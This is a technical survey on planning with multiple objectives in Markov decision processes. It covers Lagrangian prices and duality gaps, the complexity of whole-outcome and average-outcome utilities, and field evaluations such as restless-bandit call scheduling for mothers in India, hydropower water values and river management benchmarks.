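Allowing randomisation does not help if the user has whole-outcome utility, because (4,4) is still the best choice and still unsupported. A designer can reward the three outcomes directly with 9, 16 and 9, but those numbers are the user's utilities and cannot come from a price per unit of each attribute.

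### When randomising is acceptable

The case for prices is strongest when results accumulate. Someone who runs the three-action process twice and cares only about the combined totals can get a balanced (10,10) without randomizing, by taking the first action once and the third once. Taking (4,4) twice gives only (8,8).

With coin tosses, the attributes take longer to balance. After $n$ runs, the average of each attribute typically differs from 5 by about $4/\sqrt n$, which is 4 after one run and 0.4 after a hundred.

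Who bears the variation also matters. In *AETDICE*, Kim and colleagues simulate a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The best policy for average-outcome utility serves only one group in each run and balances the groups across runs, while the best policy for whole-outcome utility serves both groups in every run. If each run were a day and the passengers had to get to work, better service the next day would do little for the group left waiting.

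### Indivisible resources

Prices can also fail because a resource comes in lumps. Suppose two jobs need 3 units of a resource each and are worth 9 and 8, and only 5 units are available. One job fits, so the best possible value is 9. If the planner drops the limit and charges $\lambda$ per unit instead, crediting itself with the value of the 5 units, it can earn

$$\max(9-3\lambda,0)+\max(8-3\lambda,0)+5\lambda .$$

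As with the airline's bid prices, this bound is never below the true optimum. It is smallest at $\lambda=8/3$, where it equals 14⅓, which is 5⅓ above the true optimum. This difference is called the *duality gap*. It arises because the bound counts the first job and two-thirds of the second, a combination the planner cannot carry out.

The price is also wrong as a guide to buying more units. A sixth unit would raise the best value by 8, because the second job would then fit, while losing the fifth unit would not lower it. The price is 8/3 because it divides the second job's value evenly among the 3 units that job needs.

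If the limit applies only on average, randomising closes the gap. Doing both jobs two-thirds of the time and only the first job otherwise uses 5 units and earns 14⅓ on average. That might suit a budget that carries over from month to month, but not a lorry that can never carry more than 5 tonnes.

Scale helps even when the limit is strict. Suppose there are $N$ copies of each job and a shared budget of $5N$ units.

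| Copies of each job | Budget | Best value | Price-based bound | Gap per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 14.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 28.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 43 | 43.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 138 | 143.33 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,428 | 1,433.33 | 0.05 |

The budget leaves at most 2 units that cannot complete a job, so the total gap never exceeds 5⅓ and the gap per copy shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows.

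In an MDP the parts also change at random, which adds a second source of loss. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies $N$ identical parts that share several budgets. The share of parts in any given state typically fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and earlier methods for this general problem guaranteed a loss per part of that order. The paper's policy responds in proportion to small fluctuations, so that surpluses and shortfalls cancel on average. The remaining loss comes mainly from the rounding needed to assign whole actions to whole parts, and is of order $1/N$. Going from 100 parts to 10,000 cuts the guaranteed loss per part by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. The result requires, among other conditions, that the system tends to return to its ideal mix of states after a small disturbance.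 For restless bandits, under similar conditions, the loss can shrink exponentially as $N$ grows.

These results assume that the parts change independently given their states and actions. Suppose instead that a storm damages all $N$ machines on half of all days, and a crew can repair only half of them before the damage becomes permanent. A limit that holds only on average would let the crew repair every machine on stormy days and none on calm ones. This is twice as many as the crew can actually repair, so the bound is twice the achievable value however large $N$ is. Setting a separate limit and price for stormy days removes this gap.

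More detailed prices can help in other problems. Niño-Mora describes a method by Brown and Smith that uses one multiplier for each period and, under certain conditions, becomes optimal as the problem grows. Niño-Mora also reports a case in which a Lagrangian bound and its policy do not become optimal at any scale. In that case, a different simplification of the problem, the *dynamic fluid relaxation*, gives a bound and policy that do. Linear programmes can also give tighter bounds, but *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) notes that Lagrangian relaxations take less computation.

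## How much harder does planning become?

Replacing a weighted sum with a richer objective sometimes adds almost no computation and sometimes makes the best plan practically impossible to find. The difficulty often depends less on the number of attributes than on where the planner applies the utility function and whether it may randomise.

### The baseline

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the work of solving it grows with the length of its description. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve.

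Ordinary planning is in P when the description lists every state, action, probability and reward. The proof turns the Bellman equation into a linear programme. The planner looks for the numbers $v(s)$ with the smallest sum that satisfy

$$v(s)\ \ge\ R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

Each $v(s)$ must be at least as large as the value any action can achieve, and minimising the sum lowers it until it equals the value of the best action. The office robot's problem has 20 unknowns and 100 inequalities.

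Littman and colleagues note that planners rarely use this method because it is slow in practice. One popular alternative is *policy iteration*, which evaluates a policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. On one family of problems, a version that changes the action in only one state at a time goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies for $N$ states, or more than 8 million for 50 states. Updating every state at once takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor.

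Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is also P-complete. A very fast parallel algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most researchers think that is impossible, so adding processors is unlikely to make planning very fast. If the process involves no chance, however, many processors working together can solve it very quickly.

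Several richer objectives are not much harder to plan for than this baseline. A weighted sum of the attributes gives an ordinary MDP, and a strict ranking of them requires solving at most one ordinary MDP per attribute. If utility is a concave function of the average outcome and the planner may randomise, planning means maximising that function over the state-action frequencies, which standard methods can do in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy.

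### Whole-outcome utility and the partition problem

Whole-outcome utility is different. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

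The *partition problem* is a well-known NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 can be split this way, because 3 + 1 + 1 = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

Any such list $a_1,\dots,a_n$ can become a planning problem. At step $i$ the planner adds $a_i$ to one of two totals, $x$ or $y$, then moves to step $i+1$. The problem is deterministic and undiscounted, and utility is the smaller of the two final totals. Let $S$ be the sum of the list.

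1. The two totals always add up to $S$, so the smaller one is at most $S/2$.
2. It equals $S/2$ only if both totals do, and then the planner has split the list evenly.
3. Randomising cannot help. The expected utility of a random plan is an average over deterministic plans, so it reaches $S/2$ only if one of those plans does.
4. The best whole-outcome utility is therefore $S/2$ exactly when an even split exists.

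Writing down this MDP takes little longer than writing down the list. A polynomial-time planner for whole-outcome utility would therefore solve the partition problem in polynomial time, so planning for whole-outcome utility is NP-hard. The difficulty comes entirely from the utility function, since the process is deterministic and planning in it would be easy with a single reward.

Average-outcome utility makes the problem trivial. The planner can ignore the numbers and toss a fair coin for each one, so that both totals average $S/2$. No policy can do better, because the two averages always add up to $S$. For the list above, coin tossing scores 5. However, only 10 of the 64 possible assignments split the list evenly, and the smaller of the two totals in each run averages about 3.2.

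Simple rules can also solve some cases of the original problem. Adding each number in turn to the smaller total gives equal totals for 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. But for 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 it gives 7 and 5, although an equal split exists (3 + 3 = 2 + 2 + 2).

### How fast the augmented state grows

The proof relies on long numbers. When the numbers are short, the planner can use the augmented state again and list every value that $x$ could have reached so far. In the first example, $x$ can be anything from 0 to 5 after three steps, and the list never has more than 11 entries. For twenty 30-digit numbers, the list could have more than a million entries, and each further number could double it.

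An algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial* if its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers, but not necessarily in their number of digits. A problem is *strongly NP-hard* if it remains NP-hard even when the numbers are small, which rules out a pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP.

Pseudo-polynomial methods can still require a lot of memory. Suppose an MDP has 1,000 states, and each total can be any whole number from 0 to 100.

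| Totals tracked | Augmented states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 101,000 |
| 2 | 10,201,000 |
| 3 | 1,030,301,000 |
| 4 | about 104 billion |

With three totals, a single table of values takes about 8 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. Recording each total to one decimal place would raise the number of states to about a trillion. These are upper limits, since many combinations of totals may be unreachable.

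*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) bounds the number of augmented states needed to track one total. If rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and the process lasts $T$ steps, there are at most $|S|(2KT+1)$ augmented states, where $|S|$ is the number of ordinary states. If rewards can be any fractions, the number may grow exponentially with $T$.

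The planner can limit that growth by rounding every reward down to a multiple of $\delta$, which changes the total by at most $\delta T$. If it rounded each of the twenty 30-digit numbers down to a multiple of $S/2000$, it would have at most 2,001 values of $x$ to track, and the best plan for the rounded numbers would fall short of the true optimum by at most 1 per cent of $S$. A nearly even split is therefore easy to find, although NP-hardness rules out a fast exact method here (if P and NP differ).

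### A million Pareto-optimal totals

The number of Pareto-optimal deterministic plans can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the list is $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$. Every way of assigning the numbers gives a different $x$, because each whole number has only one binary form. The two totals always add up to $2^n-1$, so raising one lowers the other and no pair dominates another. All $2^n$ pairs are therefore Pareto-optimal among deterministic plans. With $n=20$, a process with only 21 states has 1,048,576 such pairs.

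A good approximation needs far fewer vectors. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that a list of polynomial size is always enough if the planner drops near-duplicates within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, as Perny and colleagues suggest. The proof divides each attribute's range into intervals whose upper end is $1+\varepsilon$ times the lower end, and keeps one vector from each non-empty box of the resulting grid.

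With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the range from 1 to 1,048,575 needs 146 intervals. As $x$ rises and $y$ falls, the pairs pass through at most 291 boxes, and two more pairs contain a zero. The planner can therefore keep fewer than 300 pairs instead of a million. The guarantee weakens quickly with more attributes, because each one multiplies the number of boxes by its number of intervals. At 146 intervals per attribute, a grid for three attributes has more than 3 million boxes.

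Even when a short list exists, the planner may not be able to find it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that the planner can find it in polynomial time exactly when it can solve a *gap problem*. Given a target for each attribute, the planner must either produce a solution that meets every target or correctly report that none exceeds all of them by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. If mixtures of solutions are acceptable, this is no harder than approximating the problem with a single objective. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) applies these ideas to discounted MDPs. With randomised policies, a planner can find an approximate Pareto set in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$, but exponential in the number of attributes.

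Deterministic policies are harder to handle. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give a sufficient condition, which is that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm can decide whether some solution has a value of exactly $K$. Shortest-path problems meet this condition, but Foote and Chu argue in *Polynomial Time Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes with Many Objectives* that MDPs do not.

Their proof uses the problem of visiting every city on a map exactly once. Each move to another city earns 1, stopping earns nothing, and the discount factor is one half. With four cities, a complete tour makes three moves and earns $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14=1.75$, while a shorter tour earns less. A policy that returns to a city must choose the same road as before, so it repeats the same loop forever and earns 2. Therefore, some policy earns exactly 1.75 only if a complete tour exists.

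This proves the exact problem NP-hard, but the claim of strong NP-hardness needs more support. The rewards are all 0 or 1, but the target's denominator doubles with each additional city, which is too fast for a proof of strong NP-hardness. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't rule out a fast approximation. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis point out that some problems have one without meeting the condition in their paper.

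Foote and Chu also propose an approximate form of convex hull value iteration for processes without chance. It shortens every list of vectors on every pass, so small losses can build up. For $N$ states, the share of the best value that it guarantees for any weights is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{N}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/(1+\varepsilon)} .$$

With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this is only 34 per cent. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 per cent raises it to 99 per cent but, with two attributes, also raises the limit on each list's length 10,000-fold. In a small test, the method kept 19 vectors, compared with 101 for the exact method. But it took over a minute because the program searched every box of the grid, while the exact method took about four seconds.

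### What one coin can save

Even when only average totals matter, forbidding randomisation can make planning NP-hard. In the process built from 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, deciding whether a deterministic policy can reach at least 5 in both totals is again the partition problem. Chatterjee and colleagues use this construction to prove that the question is *NP-complete*, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. It is in NP because a planner can quickly compute the totals of any proposed policy. If the policy may randomise, the planner can answer the question in polynomial time by adding the targets to the linear conditions on the frequencies.

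Two attributes are enough to make the deterministic version hard, as Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) also show for expected rewards. They solve it with a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programmes can take exponential time, but good software solves many of them. Feinberg (2000) proves in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy under limits on other totals is NP-hard too, because a special case is the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once.

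The planner may need very little randomness to avoid this. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with $M$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, that policy randomises in at most one state.

Suppose the list is 7 and 3, and the planner must maximize $x$ while keeping the average of $y$ at 5 or more. A deterministic planner has to put 7 into $y$, which leaves 3 for $x$. A randomized planner can put 7 into $y$ with probability 5/7 and otherwise into $x$, and always put 3 into $x$, which gives both an average of 5.

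### Limits on variance

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same kind of list to show that planning with a limit on variance is NP-hard. In their construction, the process stops at once with probability one half, leaving a total of zero. Otherwise the planner passes through $n$ states and gains or loses $a_i$ in state $i$. The variance is zero only if this total is also zero, so the gains must equal the losses. For the usual list, the planner can gain 3, 1 and 1 and lose 2, 2 and 1.

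Planning becomes even harder if the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, not on the running total. The problem is then strongly NP-hard. The same action has to suit every history that leads to a state, so the planner must work out which choices are compatible. Including the running total in the state removes that restriction but makes the state larger.

With the larger state, $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ are linear functions of the frequencies, where $W$ is the total, but the variance, $\mathbb{E}[W^2]-(\mathbb{E}[W])^2$, is not. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore divide the possible means into short intervals and solve a linear programme for each, minimising $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$. This approximates the trade-off between mean and variance in pseudo-polynomial time. They found no pseudo-polynomial method for deciding exactly whether a policy can keep the variance within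 a given limit, except when that limit is zero. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the enlarged problem as intractable when the state is continuous and has many dimensions.

### Budgets and deadlines

When outcomes are uncertain, planning with whole-outcome utility is hard even with one attribute. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies questions such as whether some travel plan gets a person from Copenhagen to Kyoto within 15 hours with a probability above 0.9. In this example, utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise.

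Two larger classes, PSPACE and EXP, describe the difficulty of planning. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, including all of NP. EXP contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time, including all of PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything in it. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXP-complete problem, while the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems is believed but unproven.

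Haase and Kiefer prove that staying within a single budget is PSPACE-complete if the process can never return to an earlier state. This is probably harder than the partition problem. Suppose the planner chooses whether to add the first number to a total, a coin toss determines whether the second is added, and so on in alternation, and the planner wants to hit a target exactly. A solution to the partition problem is a short list that anyone can check, but here the planner needs a response to every sequence of coin tosses, and there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 tosses.

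The problem is EXP-complete when the process can return to earlier states and the goal is a logical combination of budget limits (such as "at most 100, but not between 40 and 60"). Haase and Kiefer leave open whether a single limit is as hard for such processes. They also show that guaranteeing a minimum benefit within a maximum cost is EXP-complete.

Even checking a finished plan can be hard. If the plan fixes every action and the process never returns to an earlier state, deciding whether the plan stays within budget with at least a given probability is complete for the complexity class PP. A problem in PP amounts to deciding whether at least half of a huge number of equally likely cases have some property. PP includes NP, so checking the plan is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

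Planning journeys with a time limit is easier than these results suggest. All times over the limit count the same, so the planner can stop counting there. With 1,000 places and a limit of 15 hours measured in minutes, there are about 900,000 augmented states, which an ordinary computer can handle. Planning becomes hard again if the limit has many digits and small differences matter.

### Fairness between many people

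*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of several people's totals, and it ranks outcomes the same way as the product of those totals. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things. To treat them fairly, the assistant needs to remember who got their favourite in earlier weeks.

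Maximising expected Nash welfare over whole outcomes is *APX-hard*, even when the environment is deterministic. This means that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain fixed margin of the best result. The proof treats each state as an item and each action as a choice of who receives it, so planning includes the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which is known to be hard. By contrast, the Nash welfare of average totals is easy to maximise with a randomised policy.

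Rounding made the two-total problem easy to approximate, but it doesn't help here because the number of people can grow. If each person's total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, ten people have $101^{10}$ possible combinations.

Fan and colleagues propose *Welfare Q-learning*, a practical method that learns one vector of estimated future totals for each state and action. It adds the totals so far to each vector and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. They prove that learning converges, but given the hardness result, there is no reason to expect it to find the best policy in general. In two simulated environments, the method did substantially better than both the best weighted sum and the best mixture of policies that each serve one person.

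Learning may also take longer with more people. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on *regret*, the total shortfall while a program learns. For $n$ people and runs of $H$ steps, the bound is proportional to $n(H/2)^n$, so with runs of 10 steps, each additional person multiplies it by more than 5. If welfare is the product of people's totals, some of this growth only reflects the larger scale on which welfare is measured, since a product of $n$ totals of up to $H$ can be as large as $H^n$.

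### Short descriptions of enormous problems

The single reward also loses its advantage when the problem has a short description but a huge number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion states, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states takes exponential time in the length of the description.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, report that finding a plan that reaches a goal with a required probability is EXP-complete for such descriptions, and PSPACE-complete if the plan must finish within a polynomial number of steps. These results hold even without a second attribute or a curved utility function.

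They illustrate such descriptions with a sandcastle. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if not, and an attempt to dig a moat works half the time. With two actions available, building twice succeeds with probability 7/16, while digging and then building succeeds with probability 3/8. These calculations are short because there are only two facts to track, but evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete in general. Finding a good sequence of limited length is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems that an algorithm could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP calculation.

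Restless bandits have short descriptions too, since a few lines about each machine are enough to define all the joint states. In 1999 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, which is a good reason to use an approximation such as Whittle's index.

An instruction to keep three running totals is short, but it describes a very large state space, so enlarging the state moves the difficulty instead of removing it. Uncertainty about the present state can also make planning hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with a partially observed state is PSPACE-complete, so solving a POMDP to choose interview questions is not an easy way to avoid a difficult objective.

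### How much data a curved utility function needs

A program that learns from experience also has to collect samples. For ordinary rewards, the number needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times the data. For concave average-outcome utility, the best previous guarantee for programs that improve a policy in small steps required a number of samples that grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, or about 10,000 times the data for ten times the accuracy. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, by mixing small and large batches.

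Earlier methods used the extra data to reduce the bias in the estimated slope of the utility function. In the worst case, this bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt B$ for a batch of $B$ runs, so each update needed about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ runs.

Ganesh and Aggarwal also show that ordinary batches are enough if the utility function is smooth enough. The logarithm is smooth enough as long as the totals stay away from zero. In the earlier irrigation example, with a true average of 5 and estimates of 4 or 6, the estimated slope is too high by about 0.0083 on average. Four times as much data halves the spread, giving estimates of 4.5 or 5.5, and reduces the bias to about 0.0020. The errors above and below nearly cancel, so the bias shrinks roughly as $1/B$.

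With enough data, learning a concave average-outcome utility need not be much harder than learning a single reward. This does not hold for whole-outcome utility, where planning is NP-hard even when every probability is known.

### Complexity by objective

In all but the last two rows of the table, the description lists every state. "Current state" means that the policy ignores earlier history, and "running totals" means that the policy can use those totals.

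| Objective | Policy type | Complexity | Practical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Deterministic, current state | P-complete | Value iteration or policy iteration |
| Strict ranking | Deterministic, current state | Polynomial | One MDP per attribute |
| Targets for average totals | Randomised, current state | Polynomial | Linear programme |
| Targets for average totals | Deterministic, current state | NP-complete | Mixed-integer programme |
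| Concave average-outcome utility | Randomised, current state | Polynomial to any chosen accuracy | Convex optimisation |
| Approximate Pareto set | Randomised, current state | Polynomial for a fixed number of attributes | Grid of targets |
| Whole-outcome utility without chance | Deterministic, running totals | NP-hard | Augmented state, with rounding |
| Mean with a limit on variance | Randomised, running total | NP-hard | Linear programmes on the augmented state |
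| Mean with a limit on variance | Current state and time only | Strongly NP-hard | Let the policy see the total |
| Chance of meeting one budget, no return to earlier states | Deterministic, running total | PSPACE-complete | Augmented state up to the budget |
| Chance of meeting a combination of budget limits | Deterministic, running total | EXP-complete | Augmented state up to the largest limit |
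| Expected Nash welfare for many people | Running totals | APX-hard | Welfare Q-learning |
| Restless bandits | Joint state of all projects | PSPACE-hard | Whittle's index |
| One goal, compact description | Any | EXP-complete | Search for short plans |

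## Do richer objectives give better plans in use?

Richer objectives make planning harder, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better plans than a carefully chosen single reward would. Few studies test this directly. Most compare a new method with doing nothing, a crude rule or a few fixed weights, so part of any gain may come from better predictions or extra information rather than from the richer objective.

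### Phone calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff have time to phone only some of them. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used Whittle's index to decide whom to phone. The reward is 1 for each week in which a woman listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward has only one attribute, the trial tests the use of an opportunity cost but not a curved utility function.

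The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. Staff phoned about 225 women a week in each of two groups, choosing by the index in one and by date of enrolment in the other. The third group received no extra calls. Each week they counted how far the number of listeners had fallen below its starting level, then added up these weekly losses. The total for the group without extra calls was 1,944 weeks of listening.

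| Order of calls | Weeks of listening saved | Saved per call | Reduction in loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle's index | 622 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.044 |
| Date of enrolment | 101 | 0.06 | 5% | 0.74 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. It was 0.098 for the comparison between the index and enrolment order, above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

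Enrolment order is also a weak baseline. In the first week, 36 per cent of its calls went to women who were already listening, compared with none of the index's calls. Phoning only women who had stopped listening would avoid these wasted calls without an index, but the trial did not test that rule.

It also did not include a rule that ranks women by the expected gain in the next week alone. Suppose one woman has stopped listening but has a 60 per cent chance of returning each week, and a call raises this to 90 per cent for the next week. Another woman will never return unless someone phones, and a call gives her a 25 per cent chance of listening for the remaining ten weeks. A caller following this rule would phone the first woman, although that call adds only about half a week of listening on average and a call to the second would add 2.5 weeks.

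In simulations by Mate and colleagues, the short-sighted rule could do worse than choosing at random, but the simulated populations were designed to expose its weakness. In simulations based on ARMMAN's data, *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) found that the rule did about as well as the index. The index may therefore have beaten enrolment order mainly by avoiding obviously wasted calls.

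### The predictions behind the price

A later trial kept the index but changed how a program learned the probabilities behind it. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of 3,000 women. For one group, the program learned to predict behaviour as accurately as possible. For another, it learned whatever predictions produced the best call list when tested on past records. Staff phoned 300 women a week in each of these two groups for six weeks and did not call the third group.

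The first method reduced the loss of listening by 10 per cent and the second by 31 per cent. Both used the same reward, index rule and number of calls, so the difference came from the predictions.

These percentages are less certain than they look. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) reanalysed the trial and could not establish that calls chosen by the first method helped on average. The result for the second method was borderline, though the effect was clearer for women selected in the early weeks. By the end, staff had phoned 60 per cent of each group, so better selection could make little difference.

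The Markov assumption can also limit how well Whittle's index performs. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) dropped the assumption and, in a test on ARMMAN's data, nearly doubled the number of extra messages heard compared with the index.

Listening is only a stand-in for health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) followed 34,453 women and surveyed some of those the index selected for calls, along with similar women in a group that received no calls. In the first two of three enrolment cohorts, 30.6 per cent of the women phoned were still taking calcium after giving birth, against 24.4 per cent of those not phoned (p = 0.041). The figures for iron were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent (p = 0.098).

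The survey had more than 20 questions, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and only two did. The second was the baby's weight, which the paper treats as a test of the mother's knowledge. But nearly all mothers in both groups said they knew the weight, and the scoring counted 2.5 or more as correct, so the question measured how heavy the babies were. The survey also left out women in the called group who had not answered the health worker's call, but applied no such filter to the comparison group. The study had no group called in a different order, so it cannot show whether the index improved health more than a simpler rule would have.

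### Water values in a simulated power system

Hydropower planners use prices in a similar way. A *water value* is the shadow price of energy stored in a reservoir, given the water level and the time of year. *Evaluation of Methods for Long-term Hydropower Planning in Electricity Market Models* (Nycander and Böhlmark, 2025) compares two programs that use water values, BID3 and EMPS, with a simpler rule. The rule calculates an average best water level for each week and plans to close half the gap to it over the next few weeks.

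They tested all three on an invented two-region power system resembling Sweden's, over 100 simulated years. Costs included fuel and a charge of €5,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand.

| Method | Cost with default settings (€/MWh) | Cost after tuning (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| BID3 | 13.25 | 12.24 |
| Target water levels | 13.87 | 12.69 |
| EMPS | 15.37 | 12.72 |

Tuning saved between €1.01 and €2.65, while the tuned methods differed by at most €0.48. A researcher who compared the default EMPS with a tuned target rule would have found a large advantage for target levels, although the two methods are almost equal when both are tuned.

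BID3 kept a small lead. Its price for water in one reservoir depends on the level of the other, whereas EMPS calculates each region's prices separately. This probably helped, but a system with two regions also suits BID3 unusually well, because BID3 has to combine reservoirs in larger systems. Nycander and Böhlmark tuned the methods on the same 100 years used for the final comparison, which makes the tuned results look better than they are.

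With default settings, the cost ranking also depends on the charge for shortages. EMPS had the lowest fuel costs but the most shortages, and it would have been cheaper overall than BID3 if the charge had been below about €1,800. After tuning, BID3 had the lowest costs at any charge. All three methods minimised one total cost, so the study compares ways of planning for a single reward and does not test whether that reward reflects what people want.

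Guisández, Pérez-Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *Should environmental constraints be considered in linear programming based water value calculators?*, added environmental limits to the calculation of water values, which are prices for stored water. This took more computing time, and using the new values was not always profitable.

### Menus for two rivers

*MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated dams to test methods that find sets of trade-offs between objectives. The Nile simulation had four objectives, and the simulation of the Susquehanna in the United States had six. Each method trained for 48 hours. EMODPS, a specialist method that varies a population of policies and keeps the best trade-offs, was the benchmark for GPI-LS, which learns a policy for one set of weights after another, and CAPQL, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour to a weighted sum of the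 objectives.

| River | Method | Policies found | Hypervolume (% of EMODPS) | Expected utility (% of EMODPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | EMODPS | 845 | 100 | 100 |
| Nile | GPI-LS | 28 | 90 | 95 |
| Nile | CAPQL | 31 | 20 | 46 |
| Susquehanna | EMODPS | 969 | 100 | 100 |
| Susquehanna | GPI-LS | 90 | 18 | 60 |
| Susquehanna | CAPQL | 68 | 3 | 98 |

Expected utility is the average score for users with different weights, each of whom picks the policy on the list that scores best under their own weights. CAPQL almost matched EMODPS on the Susquehanna by this measure but did very poorly by hypervolume, so which method seems better can depend on the measure.

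Training time also matters. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the Nile test with a shorter training run, in which GPI-LS reached only 68 per cent of EMODPS's hypervolume.

The Nile result gives some support for using a single reward. GPI-LS assumes a weighted sum, so an engineer who planned for 28 well-chosen sets of weights could have produced a similar list of policies. Such a list would still be useful if it helped Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia agree on a better policy than an engineer would have picked for them. The study did not ask anyone to choose from the lists, nor did it compare them with one carefully tuned policy.

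*Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management* (Giuliani, Castelletti and Mason, 2016) reports a clearer advantage for a trade-off set. On Vietnam's Hoa Binh reservoir, EMODPS's policies dominated those from dynamic programming, the step-by-step method based on the Bellman equation. An exact solution for positive weights cannot be dominated, so if the comparison used such weights, the gain came from avoiding approximations in the dynamic programme rather than from a better objective.

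In flood control, planners often use fixed weights because recalculating the Pareto set at every step takes too long. *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024) notes that the right weights may change during a flood and describes a method that adjusts them as the flood proceeds.

### Routes with two costs

Finding a menu of plans is easier when each action has only one possible result. According to IDM Lab's *Planning with Realistic Preference Models*, Sven Koenig's group now works on speeding up searches for routes that trade off costs such as travel time and energy. The group's papers from 2025 and 2026 cover bi-objective search, approximate methods for correlated costs, and a general framework for several objectives.

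Much of the work in such a search goes into checking whether an earlier path to a junction dominates a new one. If the only objectives are travel time and energy use, and the program examines paths in order of travel time, every earlier path to the junction was at least as fast. The program therefore only has to compare the new path's energy use with the lowest found there so far. With tolls as a third objective, one stored number is no longer enough, because an earlier path may use less energy but cost more in tolls.

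A faster search produces the menu of routes in less time. Running times don't show whether drivers choose better routes from that menu than they would get from a satnav that uses one sensible exchange rate between minutes and energy.

### AETDICE's robots

Kim and colleagues tested a nonlinear objective on a simulated four-legged robot that earns separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. Utility in each direction is $e^{R/50}$, where $R$ is that direction's total reward for a run. The objective averages each utility over runs, then adds the logarithms of the two averages. It favours runs that go far in one direction, provided that both directions get a share of the runs.

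| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| All weight on the first direction | 12.91 |
| Equal weights | 13.05 |
| All weight on the second direction | 12.25 |
| AETDICE | 13.69 |

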